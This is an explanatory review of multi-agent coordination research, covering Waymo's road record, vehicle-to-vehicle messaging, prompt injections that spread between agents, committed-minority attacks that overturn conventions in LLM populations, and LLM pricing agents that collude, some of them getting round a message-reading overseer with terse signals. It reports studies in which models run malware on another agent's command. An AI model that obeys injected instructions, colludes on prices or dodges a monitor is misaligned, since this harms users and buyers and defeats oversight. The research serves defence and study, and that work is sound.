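A small amount of human driving data can bring agents closer to human conventions. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, first trained a network to imitate 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a second network through about 60 years of simulated self-play, penalising it for departing from what the imitator would do. Among replayed human traffic, the second network caused a collision in 0.7% of scenarios, compared with 2.1% for an agent trained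 by self-play alone and 1.6% for an imitator trained on 52 days of human driving without self-play. The test measured whether the agent fitted in with what people had already done. It couldn't show whether people would have adapted to the agent, because the replayed drivers couldn't react to it.

### Driverless cars on real roads

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, has the longest public record. In November 2026, Fortune reported the company's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, which found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence that driverless cars can share roads safely with people, but it doesn't measure coordination separately, because the cars also avoid crashes by never being tired or distracted. Crash figures also leave out standoffs, since two cars that wait for each other don't collide. *Zero-Shot Coordination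 among LLM Agents* isolates this tie-breaking problem in its narrow-tunnel task and reports that it has also occurred with Waymo's cars.

Waymo's cars have had more trouble where police or road crews have suspended the usual rules. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that cars had repeatedly driven into active construction zones, and that one had tried to pass a police traffic break, in which officers hold back the vehicles behind them. Waymo said the incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

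Human drivers know that cones and temporary signs override the lane markings in a construction zone, and that a police officer running a traffic break overrides the speed limit, even when the lane ahead looks clear. A car can follow the ordinary convention perfectly and still be wrong, like the maintenance robot that drives to a flooded bay.

Waymo responded by stopping freeway trips everywhere, not only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where the company had allowed them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. One decision at headquarters therefore changed how cars behaved in several states, which would be impossible with independent drivers.

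Waymo's cars depend on the company in other ways too. They use the same driving software and maps, so an encounter between two of them is closer to self-play than to an encounter between unfamiliar agents. They can ask remote staff for advice when a situation is unclear. The company has also said that a car that finds a changed road can report the change to its operations centre and the rest of the fleet, so the cars share information through a central service even if they don't negotiate with each other at junctions.

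A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how dependence on a link to remote staff can delay cars that already have a suitable rule. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead traffic light as an all-way stop, as human drivers are supposed to do. By the company's account, the cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights that day. But some stopped to request confirmation from remote staff, and the backlog of requests added to the congestion.

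The central service that distributes maps or software matters more to security than the lack of messages between cars. Although an attacker who compromised one car would have no direct way to instruct its neighbours, one who compromised the central service might reach the whole fleet at once.

### Vehicle-to-vehicle messages

Engineers have also designed systems that let cars message each other directly. Each car usually broadcasts its position, speed, direction and braking by radio about ten times a second. In 2017, the US road safety agency proposed requiring this in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023, so most American drivers still drive without it.

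The main benefit of radio messages is that they can alert a car to things its driver or cameras can't see, such as a car approaching from behind a building or one braking hard two vehicles ahead. Sisask and colleagues name hidden objects as an obstacle to using their agents on real streets, because the simulator showed the agents everything nearby. Cars could also use messages to share what they are about to do, which the Gigaflow agents had to guess from each other's movement.

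Cars that exchange messages still need rules. Four cars at a crossroads could tell each other their positions and still all wait, unless they also had a rule for choosing which goes first, such as "the lowest identification number goes first". Radio messages can also fail, so each car needs a safe way to proceed when it receives none.

The channel also creates work that drivers relying on their eyes don't have. A receiver has to verify that a message came from a car and not a transmitter by the roadside. Designers therefore have cars sign their messages digitally, which requires an organisation to issue the credentials and cancel those of cars that misbehave. The credentials must also change often, or anyone with a receiver could use them to track where people drive.

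A valid signature proves only that the sender holds a valid credential. A car with a faulty sensor, or one under an attacker's control, can sign a false position and make others brake for a vehicle that isn't there. The receiver can check the message against its own camera images, but not when the reported car is behind a building, which is when the message would be most useful.

The format limits the damage. As long as the receiving software treats the fields only as numbers, an attacker can send a car false information about the traffic but can't give it a new task.

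### What does not carry over to software agents

Road conventions depend on conditions that software agents often lack. Drivers can see each other enter a junction, and a driver who pretends to yield and then accelerates risks being hit. Software agents may not see each other's work until a file has changed or a payment has gone through, and an agent that breaks a convention may lose nothing.

Traffic also has outside enforcement. Police can stop a driver, and courts can make the driver pay for damage, so obeying the rules is usually in the driver's own interest. This partly solves Tennenholtz's problem of laws that are irrational to follow. Licensing also lets the authorities act before anybody is hurt. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) explains that California imposed its freeway ban by restricting two permits that Waymo already held. An agent that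 joins a shared code repository usually has no such permit. The platform can cut off its account, but its operator may be able to open another.

Road rules have also had generations to settle, and people now follow them even where no law requires it. Golchoubian, Ghafurian and colleagues (2021), in *What are Social Norms for Low-speed Autonomous Vehicle Navigation in Crowded Environments?*, asked 116 people in the United States and Canada how a self-driving golf cart should move through a shopping mall or an airport. Those who imagined themselves as pedestrians wanted it to keep to the left of a corridor where everyone was walking the same way, mostly because faster vehicles use the left lane on the road. When two companies' agents meet in a new workspace, they may share no habit this well learned. Each may bring a different one from elsewhere, as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 did when they chose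 opposite meanings for the same light.

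## Attack experiments on messages and on conventions

The experiments on unfamiliar partners had no hostile players. Other researchers have attacked agent teams, some by planting instructions that spread from agent to agent in messages, and others by adding agents that repeat one choice until the rest adopt it. The second kind of attack requires neither planted instructions nor a message channel.

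### How an injected instruction spreads

An agent can pass on a prompt injection without obeying it. For example, an agent that reads company reports might copy a hidden instruction into its notes for a second agent. The second agent then has no indication that the text came from outside.

If the planted text also gets each agent that reads it to repeat it, it can spread through a whole team. In *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026), Paul and Nandy credit Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) with first demonstrating that malicious prompts can copy themselves between agents like a computer virus.

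If an infected agent writes to k others, and each recipient has a chance p of obeying the text and passing it on, the agent infects kp others on average. Such a text therefore tends to spread when kp is above 1 and die out when it is below 1. If p is 31%, four recipients are enough for it to spread (4 × 0.31 = 1.24) but three are not (0.93). A defence that cuts p to 1.2% raises the minimum to 84 recipients, and closing the channel sets k to zero.

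Ideas can also spread without a hidden instruction. In *Mind Viruses* (2026), researchers gave one agent a goal through its system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. The agent used ordinary messages to persuade other agents to adopt the goal. Some saved it in files, so they still had it after their working memory was cleared. The goal did not spread to agents explicitly warned about self-propagating ideas.

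### Success rates and defences

Paul and Nandy attacked a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. An orchestrator directed five specialists, which retrieved documents, ran code, analysed data, checked compliance and wrote the output. The attacker controlled some of the text the agents read but none of the agents. For each of 14 routes into the team, the researchers prepared 50 attack texts and reworked those that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if the target agent did something outside its permitted role.

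| Where the attack enters | Routes | Success with prompt instructions only | Success with all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| User input | 3 | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool outputs, such as retrieved documents | 4 | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's handling of the work | 3 | 28% | 3.4% |

Paul and Nandy report an overall rate of 31.2% before the defences and 4.2% after them. But the after-defence figures in the table average 3.2%, weighted by the number of routes, so either the 4.2% or the table must be wrong.

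The most effective defence against attacks through messages was to have each agent sign its messages and attach a record of where their content came from. This alone cut the success rate of these attacks from 31% to 2.8%. Filters that checked everything entering or leaving an agent cut the success rate of attacks through tool outputs from 43% to 9.5%. Controls outside the model restricted each agent's tools, so a document reader couldn't run code even if it was hijacked. A monitor that looked for unusual patterns of messages caught 84% of attacks on the orchestrator. Together the defences added about a quarter of a second to a job that took 4.8 seconds.

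The result for signed messages is surprising. A hijacked agent can still sign what it sends, so signatures shouldn't stop it from passing on planted text, just as they don't stop a hijacked car from broadcasting a false position. The record of origins may explain most of the result, but Paul and Nandy tested it only together with the signatures.

These rates are weak evidence about current models. The team ran on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all from 2024, and for each route the researchers reported the highest of the three models' rates. But they used a fixed set of attack texts, whereas Paul and Nandy cite a review of 78 studies in which attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 85% of the time. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2025) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to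 2025 and found 3.9 times as much work on attacks as on defences.

### Do models obey other agents more readily than people?

According to tianpan.co's *The Three Attack Surfaces in Multi-Agent Communication*, 82% of 17 leading models (14 models) ran malicious commands from another agent after refusing the same commands from a user. The article doesn't name the study, but the design matches an experiment in *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025), which reports a rate of 100% for 18 models. The 82% figure probably comes from an earlier version of that paper.

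Lupinacci and colleagues tried three ways of making 18 models install malware. When a user made the request, 17 of the models installed it at least once. When the request was hidden in a document that the agent retrieved, 15 did. All 18 did when one agent read the poisoned document and passed the command to a second agent to run.

So nearly all the models were also willing to obey a user. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 had resisted either of the other attacks, so the evidence that models trust other agents more than people or documents rests on those three. The second agent's whole job was to carry out the first agent's instructions, so it may have obeyed as much because of that role as because of any special trust in AI.

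Lupinacci and colleagues counted a model as vulnerable if it ran the malware once in up to 18 attempts, so a rate of 100% doesn't mean that the models obeyed every time. A model that obeyed only 5% of the time would fail an 18-attempt test about 60% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁸). The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and their system prompts contained little advice on security.

### What remains when the messages are gone

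Seven of Paul and Nandy's 14 attack routes, the three through user input and the four through tool outputs, don't need messages between agents. Their success rates average about 33%, slightly above the average for all 14. The rates might change in a team without an orchestrator, because the attacks through user input targeted the orchestrator. But closing the message channel wouldn't protect an agent from a poisoned document it reads directly.

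Removing messages between agents would force the attacker to reach each agent separately. It could also stop attacks that depend on two agents having different abilities. In Lupinacci and colleagues' third test, the agent that read the poisoned document could not run commands, so the attack failed unless that agent could pass the command on. This protection disappears if the operator makes up for the missing messages by giving every agent both abilities.

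Agents can also affect each other through the software that runs them. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) tested simulated kitchen robots controlled by one central program. At each step, the program put every robot's observations into a single prompt and asked GPT-4o-mini what each robot should do. Hostile text in one robot's observations could therefore change what its teammates did, even though the robots sent each other no messages. Using a separate model call for each robot reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. An operator who removes the messaging tool also has to check what else the agents' prompts have in common.

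### The naming game

An attacker can also influence agents through the choices they see each other make. Researchers study this with the naming game, a repeated coordination game. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran it with populations of language models in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*. In a typical version, software pairs up 24 agents at random, and each agent in a pair picks one of ten names. Both gain 100 points if they match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, and nobody tells it that it belongs to a larger group.

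The agents reliably settle on one name. When two agents match by chance, both remember the match and become more likely to choose that name with their next partners. A small early lead can therefore grow until every agent uses the same name. Flint Ashery and colleagues found that populations could favour particular names even when agents tested alone showed no preference.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) extended this to much larger simulated populations choosing between two words. Interaction could strengthen or reverse individual agents' preferences, or create new ones. Above a certain population size, the outcome became predictable. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) puts that size at between two and about ten thousand agents, depending on the model and the words. It argues that such a pattern shouldn't count as a norm, because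 repeated runs then produce the same result. An attacker with access to the same model could therefore forecast which convention a large population will adopt.

### Had the models read about the game?

Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might be reproducing experiments from their training data. When they showed a model the instructions, it recognised a coordination game, recommended repeating any choice that had worked, and predicted that the players would soon agree.

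Flint Ashery and colleagues pointed out in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that the models treated all their partners as a single partner. If every agent had kept the first name that worked, different pairs would have stuck with different names and the population would never have agreed. A memorised script also wouldn't explain why a few agents that stuck to another name could overturn a convention, or why some populations of Llama 3.1 70B abandoned one without outside pressure.

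Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, found a simpler explanation for part of the result. Six of the twelve open-weight models he tested agreed on a name almost immediately. For the five whose full records he kept, all of the first twenty interactions were matches, always on the first name in the list. These agents were using that name as a focal point, so they did not need to develop a convention.

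When Bin Tareaf gave each agent the names in a different order, those five models took 75 to 129 interactions to agree, compared with a median of 2,076 in a standard simulation without language models. They still chose the same name as before, so they apparently favoured the name itself as well as its position. The agents did influence one another, but shared habits from training helped them agree much faster.

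### How a minority overturns a convention

A committed minority is a small group that always makes the same choice, whatever the others do. The critical mass is the smallest share of the population that such a group must make up to overturn an established convention. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) gives a figure of 25% from an experiment with people. In Flint Ashery and colleagues' populations, the critical mass ranged from 2% to 67% depending on the model.

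A rough calculation shows why the size of the minority matters. *Who Is the Influencer?* (2026) found that language models tend to choose whatever the majority of their memory favours. Suppose an agent remembers five interactions and switches once at least three of its last five partners used the new name. If two of the 24 agents are committed and everyone else still uses the old name, an ordinary agent has about a 0.6% chance of switching. If six are committed, the chance is about 12%. Tripling the number of committed agents therefore makes a switch about twenty times as likely, and each agent that switches then helps to convert others.

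Bin Tareaf recorded one such takeover. All 24 agents, running Qwen3-32B, held the same convention until six committed agents started using another name. The whole population had switched to that name after 162 interactions, an average of between 13 and 14 per agent, since each interaction involves two agents.

This was a single run, chosen as an illustration, and it used one of the two models whose conventions were easiest to overturn. A committed minority of 20% was enough in both. It took 30% in two other models and 40% in three. In two more, even 40%, the largest minority tested, did not overturn the convention.

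An outsider may be able to change a group's convention without sticking rigidly to its own. *Who Is the Influencer?* found that in populations that mixed models of different strengths, the stronger model's convention took over. An operator who adds a few agents running a better model could change the convention by accident.

### Well-connected agents

In most of these experiments, any agent could meet any other. Real agents often work with a fixed set of partners, and some have many more than others. Passaro and colleagues studied this with 10,000 simulated agents choosing between two words. They reused the group-size study's records of how four models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, respond to every possible memory, so they didn't have to run a model for each choice.

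On the most uneven network, the median critical mass was about 3% of the population when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were placed at random and 35% when they held the least connected positions. In a population of 10,000, these were roughly 260, 1,600 and 3,500 agents. The best-connected agents had about 55 partners on average and the least connected about four, so a committed agent in a central position took part in far more interactions. An orchestrator is an extreme case of a central position because every worker interacts with it.

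Results vary widely around these medians. In some Llama 3.1 populations, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 were enough to overturn the convention the model favoured less. Some other conventions were overturned only when at least 95% of the population was committed. Changing a population's convention to one the model already favours is usually much easier than changing it back.

Having more than two conventions to choose from can also help an attacker. Passaro and colleagues cite *Indirect tipping: a social attack surface in AI agent populations* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) for the finding that larger sets of conventions create indirect routes from one convention to another, which change how difficult an attack is. For example, an attacker who wants to move a population from convention A to convention C might first move it to B, if each step needs fewer committed agents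 than the direct change. Testing only the direct change could then make the population look safer than it is.

Larger groups aren't necessarily safer either. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) measured how three models responded to the prevailing opinion in groups of 20 to 500 agents. The majority's influence stayed about the same or grew slightly with group size, while the agents' own bias tended to shrink.

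### Comparing the two attacks

An attacker who uses prompt injection needs to control only something that one agent reads. Tipping a convention takes several committed agents, which keep making the same choice, and in most of the experiments these agents had to be a substantial part of the population. That is difficult inside one company's closed team but may be easy on a platform where anybody can register agents. An attacker can also combine the two methods by using injection to turn ordinary agents into committed ones.

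Injection is usually faster than changing a convention, because one message can be enough to redirect the agent that receives it. A convention changes only after many interactions, though an attacker who can wait may need fewer agents. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) simulated simple agents that copied the majority around them. When the committed agents could move around the network, the whole population eventually converted in many of the set-ups, and faster movement did the most to speed this up. These agents didn't use language models, so the result shows only that a short test can miss a slow takeover.

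Injected text can at least be found in the logs, but people may not know to look. In Lupinacci and colleagues' tests, the systems that ran malware still answered the user's question correctly. Microsoft observed attacks passing through chains of agents that did not detect them, which made the source hard to trace from any one agent.

Committed agents make choices that each look normal, so a filter has nothing suspicious to remove. During the attack, failed matches become more common while the population is divided, and the same few agents never change their choice. Someone who records every agent's choices can detect the attack from this pattern, but an individual agent that remembers five interactions probably can't.

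Injected instructions can also do a wider range of harm. An attacker can use one to request any action the agent is able to take, including running malware. A committed minority can only move the population to another option its members were already willing to choose. If a fleet of maintenance robots has learned to meet at bay 1, the attacker might get it to meet at bay 5 but couldn't make it open the gates. Such a switch matters little when the options are equally good, as in the naming game, but a great deal when one is unsafe.

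### Learned conventions and fixed rules

The naming-game agents are vulnerable because they learn from one another. An agent that adapts its choice to its recent partners will also adapt to partners an attacker controls. If agents can neither exchange messages nor observe each other's choices, a committed minority can't influence them, but they also can't develop a new convention.

Outside the laboratory, agents may also pick up conventions from strangers. In June 2026, thousands of agents found a public wiki they could edit and used it to help one another pass a timed test. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Albore and Garcia, 2026) examines how newcomers decided where to write, what to call themselves and how to work, and concludes that they copied what they saw. If so, a few misleading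 examples in a prominent place might influence many later agents.

A written rule avoids this problem if the agents don't revise it. A robot with a fixed instruction to meet at bay 1 will go there no matter how many others drive to bay 5. Committed agents can still waste its time by not turning up.

How firmly the rule holds depends on where the operator puts it. Ordinary program code doesn't change because of what other agents do, but a rule in a language model's prompt is only one part of the text that influences the model's output. In Paul and Nandy's team, four of the six agents could be made to act outside their roles even though their system prompts told them to reject unauthorised requests. The naming-game experiments didn't test how well a fixed rule in a prompt would withstand a committed minority.

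Fixing the rule beforehand also makes whoever writes or distributes it a more valuable target. Relying on a focal point does the same to whoever prepares the options, because that person can influence which one stands out. Several of Bin Tareaf's models immediately agreed on the first name in a shared list. An attacker who could reorder that list might change what a whole population of such models chose without controlling any of the agents.

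## Market experiments on collusion with and without messages

Competing sellers can collude to keep prices high by communicating, which economists call explicit collusion, or only by observing and responding to each other's behaviour, which they call tacit collusion. The distinction matters a great deal in competition law, which generally requires evidence of an agreement. Economic theory mostly ignores it, because courts won't enforce a cartel's agreement, so members are as tempted to cheat as they would be without one. Experiments can measure how much communication affects collusion.

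### How two sellers can keep a price high

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, used a simple market with 300 customers, each of whom buys one unit from the cheapest seller at any price up to 100. Production costs nothing. The sellers choose whole-number prices simultaneously, and those that tie for the lowest price split the customers.

Two sellers make the most money together if both charge 100, which earns them 15,000 each per round. But if one drops its price to 99, it gets all 300 customers and earns 29,700, while the other earns nothing. Each seller has a similar reason to undercut the other at 99, 98 and so on, so in a single round competition pushes the price down to almost nothing.

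If the sellers meet repeatedly, the fear of punishment can hold the price at 100. Suppose each expects that one price cut would make both charge almost nothing from then on. Cheating then earns just under 30,000 once, while cooperating earns 15,000 every round. If the market continues after each round with probability δ, a seller that cooperates can expect 15,000 / (1 − δ) in total. This is at least 30,000 when δ is ½ or more. With n sellers, each one's share of the high price is smaller but the reward for cheating is the same, so the condition becomes:

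δ ≥ (n − 1) / n

Four sellers need a continuation probability of at least ¾, and eight need ⅞.

The sellers don't need messages to collude, but they do need to notice each other's price cuts. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives a condition for collusion between sellers that may miss these cuts. If each seller detects a rival's cut with probability ρ, the two sellers in this example need δ ≥ 1 / (1 + ρ). The threshold is ½ if they notice every cut and about 0.91 if they notice one in ten. Tacit collusion therefore depends on sellers seeing each other's prices, which they can still do after an operator removes the messaging tool.

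Messages can still help, because the same threat could support a price of 60 or 90 as well as 100. The sellers face a coordination game in which they must settle on one price before they can enforce it.

### People with and without a chat window

Fonseca and Normann had students play this game in groups of two, four, six or eight. They played 29 rounds without communicating, then 24 rounds in which they could exchange typed messages for a minute before setting prices. The table gives the average selling price, leaving out the first five rounds.

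| Sellers | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices were higher with messages in all 24 markets. Without messages, pairs could keep the price at about half the maximum, but larger groups could not. Groups of eight did surprisingly well once they could exchange messages. The result is surprising because, after the twentieth round of each phase, the chance of another round was ⅚, less than the ⅞ that the simple theory requires for eight sellers to collude.

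Six more groups of four played in the reverse order, with messages first. Their price averaged 89.0 with messages and 67.0 after the researchers took the messages away, still far above the 6.0 in groups that had not yet talked. Practice doesn't explain this, because groups that never had messages averaged only 5.7 in their second phase. The price drifted down after the chat closed, and six markets are a small sample. Even so, an operator who closes a channel after agents have used it may leave their arrangement in place. Agents built on language models could also preserve an arrangement in their saved notes.

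The effect of messages on prices also depends on their content. Freitag, Roux and Thoni (2020), in *Communication and Market Sharing*, found that exchanging hard information raised prices only slightly, while exchanging soft information raised them substantially. Economists generally call information hard if the receiver can verify it and soft if not.

### The same test with language models

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of closing a message channel between language-model sellers. Five sellers and five buyers, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded lots of metal for 30 rounds. Each lot cost its seller $80 and was worth $100 to any buyer, so the researchers took $90 as the competitive price. Everyone could see the buyers' bids and the sellers' asking prices. When a bid met an asking price, the lot sold at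 the average of the two.

In ten sessions, each seller could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The prompt didn't suggest using messages to collude. In another ten sessions, the sellers couldn't send messages. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding an overseer and a threatening note from the seller's chief executive.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
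|---|---|---|
| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and threatening note | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and note | $96.16 | $450 |

Sellers that could message each other asked for higher prices, and their asking prices became more alike over time. Without messages, asking prices stayed above the competitive level for only about the first ten rounds. A second model that read the sellers' private reasoning also found more intent to coordinate when they could message each other. That measure is hard to interpret, because a seller that has just read a call for unity will probably mention unity in its own plan.

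The effect on actual trades is less clear. The 95% intervals for the average trade price overlap, at $88.06 to $92.87 with messages and $86.18 to $89.69 without. Sellers earned less with messages, although the intervals for profit overlap too. Dividing total profit by the average profit per lot suggests that they made about 43 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Buyers could refuse high prices, and apparently often did. High prices still do harm when buyers refuse them, because each missed trade wastes the $20 difference between what the lot costs and what it is worth.

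The chief executive's note, which threatened to decommission agents with poor margins, raised the average price by nearly $6, while adding messages had raised it by less than $3. An operator who removes messaging but tells each seller to protect its margins at all costs may therefore end up with higher prices than before.

The overseer was a model that read the sellers' messages, and the sellers' prompt included a warning that they would lose their licences if the overseer caught them colluding. If it gave their messages its highest collusion score, they were limited to five characters per message from then on. Some sent "wait" or a downward arrow. With the overseer, the average price was about as low as with no messages, but the overseer made almost no difference once the sellers also had the threatening note.

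Talking helped the students far more than it helped GPT-4.1, but we can't conclude that people are better at using messages to collude, because the two markets were too different. The students sold to automated customers that accepted any price up to 100, while the language-model sellers faced buyers that could bargain.

### Collusion through prices alone

Economists had already studied collusion between pricing programs that could not send messages. In the best-known experiment, by Emilio Calvano and colleagues in 2020, programs used Q-learning to learn by trial and error how profitable each price was after each recent combination of prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that these programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, to punish a rival for cutting its price, and then to return to the high price.

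Later researchers have reused Calvano's market. Each unit costs 1 to make, and customers shift gradually towards the cheaper seller. With two sellers, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximises their joint profit is about 1.92. Q-learning takes a very long time to settle in this market. When Keppo and colleagues trained Q-learners, they counted training as complete only after the programs' preferred prices had stayed the same for 100,000 consecutive rounds.

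Language models can start setting prices straight away. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of them in Calvano's market and instructed them to maximise long-run profit. The agents saw every past price and their own sales, but could communicate only through prices. The prompt did not suggest colluding or punishing a rival, or reveal that the rival was a computer. The agents still quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. According to Lee, the original agents ran GPT-4. A 2026 update by Fish and colleagues found the same pattern with GPT-5.2.

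Small changes in the prompt had a large effect. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the long-run version brought the pair close to the maximum joint profit. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), agents given that version already understood that cutting the price could increase sales, so the wording probably changed what they paid attention to rather than what they knew.

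Fish and colleagues also rewound some markets and replaced an agent's written reasoning with text about avoiding price wars. The agent then raised its prices substantially, so concern about price wars contributes to the high prices. Anyone who can edit an agent's notes may therefore be able to raise its prices without messaging any other seller.

It is less clear whether telling agents not to collude works. When Keppo and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5-mini agents not to collude, without explaining how to comply, the average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. But Lee describes experiments by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which outside enforcement reduced collusion and a ban in the prompt did not.

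Sellers can also collude by splitting a market. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided several products between them without communicating directly. Lee explains that each firm withdrew from the product that the other could make more cheaply. The difference in costs broke the symmetry between the firms, as numbering would between maintenance robots.

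### Would anyone punish a price cut?

High prices alone don't show that sellers are enforcing a cartel, because they might come from a fixed habit or a misunderstanding of the market. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) tested for enforcement by copying a running market, forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round, and comparing the rival's next moves in the two versions.

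In ordinary competition, a seller maximising only its current profit also lowers its price when a rival does, typically by 29 to 44% of the rival's cut. Tran and Yu therefore counted a response as punishment only if it was larger than that and the original cut was unprofitable.

A Q-learner of the type Calvano used punished a rival's price cut with one about 1.3 times as large, and the rival that had cut first lost money. Among nine prompted language-model pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched a 10% cut in full, but only two of its eight sessions reached cartel-like prices, and its average profit was not significantly above the competitive level.

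Many of the other high prices seem to be mistakes. Multiplying all costs and prices by ten should not change how competitive a market is, but it changed the result in six of seven tests on open-weight models. These models were apparently settling on familiar-looking numbers. Other models wrote about price wars but never started one.

These results weaken part of the evidence from Fish and colleagues, who found that each agent's price tended to follow its rival's previous price, as it would if the agents were rewarding and punishing each other. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a small OpenAI model that they told to care only about the current round, which gave it no reason to punish. The experiment with replaced reasoning doesn't depend on that pattern. It shows that worry about price wars raises prices, but not that a rival would retaliate.

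Tran and Yu also trained two versions of a small Qwen model, one against a program that copied its last price and the other against a program that often cheated. Paired with a copy of itself, each version typically charged twice its cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, so the two could not be told apart by prices and profits alone. The version trained against the copying program ignored a 10% price cut, so cheating was profitable. The version trained against the cheater matched the cut, which made cheating unprofitable in four of nine training runs.

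Adding messages did not produce enforcement either. In a simulated financial market, Tran and Yu let traders running Qwen3-8B send one message per round. The traders mostly proposed acting together, but none made a threat and none responded when another deviated from the group.

Which remedy will work depends on why prices are high. If sellers are punishing price cuts, hiding their prices from each other makes cuts harder to detect. If each seller is following its own habit, it may keep charging the same price however little it can see of the others' prices.

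### Similar and different sellers

The same tendencies that help two copies of a model choose the same loading bay could also lead two copies acting as sellers to set the same high price. If so, collusion should be harder in a market with different kinds of sellers.

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations. A 2024 study by Assad and colleagues, who had to infer from price patterns which stations used pricing software, found that where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose after all of them adopted it, but not when only some did. This fits the idea that similar sellers collude more easily, but fast software at every station might have raised margins even if the programs were quite different.

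Keppo and colleagues tested the effect of differences directly, using a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in Calvano's market. They made an agent patient or impatient by telling it how much to value future profits. Each row of the table averages ten runs.

| Pair of sellers | Average price | Above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% |
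| Only one can see its rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| Language model and Q-learner that keeps learning | 1.58 | 8% |
| Language model and Q-learner with fixed strategy | 1.51 | 2% |
| 32-billion and 14-billion-parameter models | 1.78 | 21% |

Pairs of a language model and a Q-learner did not settle on a stable price within 1,000 rounds. The language model held its price steady to encourage cooperation, while the Q-learner kept jumping between prices. The Q-learner had trained only with another Q-learner, so this failure resembles the low cross-play scores of agents that have learned only their own partner's conventions.

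Pairing models of different sizes barely changed the final price. The larger model held a steady price and the smaller one gradually moved towards it. The size gap may even have helped the agents coordinate by settling which one would lead.

Adding sellers reduced collusion less than Keppo and colleagues reported. Average prices were 2.00 with three sellers, 1.63 with four and 1.51 with five, which they report as 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level. They used the two-seller competitive price of 1.47 in every case, but the competitive price in this market falls to about 1.37 with three sellers, 1.33 with four and 1.31 with five. Average prices were about 46%, 23% and 15% above those levels. Four sellers therefore kept prices as far above the competitive level as two did, though they took nearly three times as long to settle, and five sellers never settled.

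When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of the tests with GPT-5-mini, differences between the sellers again lowered prices, but they stayed far above the competitive level. Two patient agents averaged 2.31, a patient agent with an impatient one averaged 2.00, and a pair in which only one could see its rival's past prices averaged 2.09. All three are above 1.92, the price that would have earned the sellers the most.

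Lee tested diversity more broadly, using cheap models from four companies, with each model set to reason as little as possible. Each market had four sellers, who could see each other's prices but not send messages. Lee scored average profit on a scale from 0 (the competitive level) to 1 (the highest possible joint profit). Markets of only Claude Haiku 4.5 sellers scored 0.79, and markets of only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sellers scored 0.72. Markets with two of each scored 0.92, while markets with one seller from each company scored only 0.02.

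Across all the markets, mixed groups averaged 0.31 and single-model groups 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After Lee corrected for testing several mixtures, none differed significantly from its single-model counterparts. In the double auctions, prices in a mixed group of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers fell between those of the two single-model groups, but the mixed group earned the highest average profit. An operator's choice of models to mix seems to matter more than whether the models differ.

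Mixing models can also disrupt coordination that the operator wants. Ballestero and colleagues found that pairs of different models were worse at matching each other's answers, so mixing models could deprive a team of the shared focal points it relies on without making it much less likely to collude.

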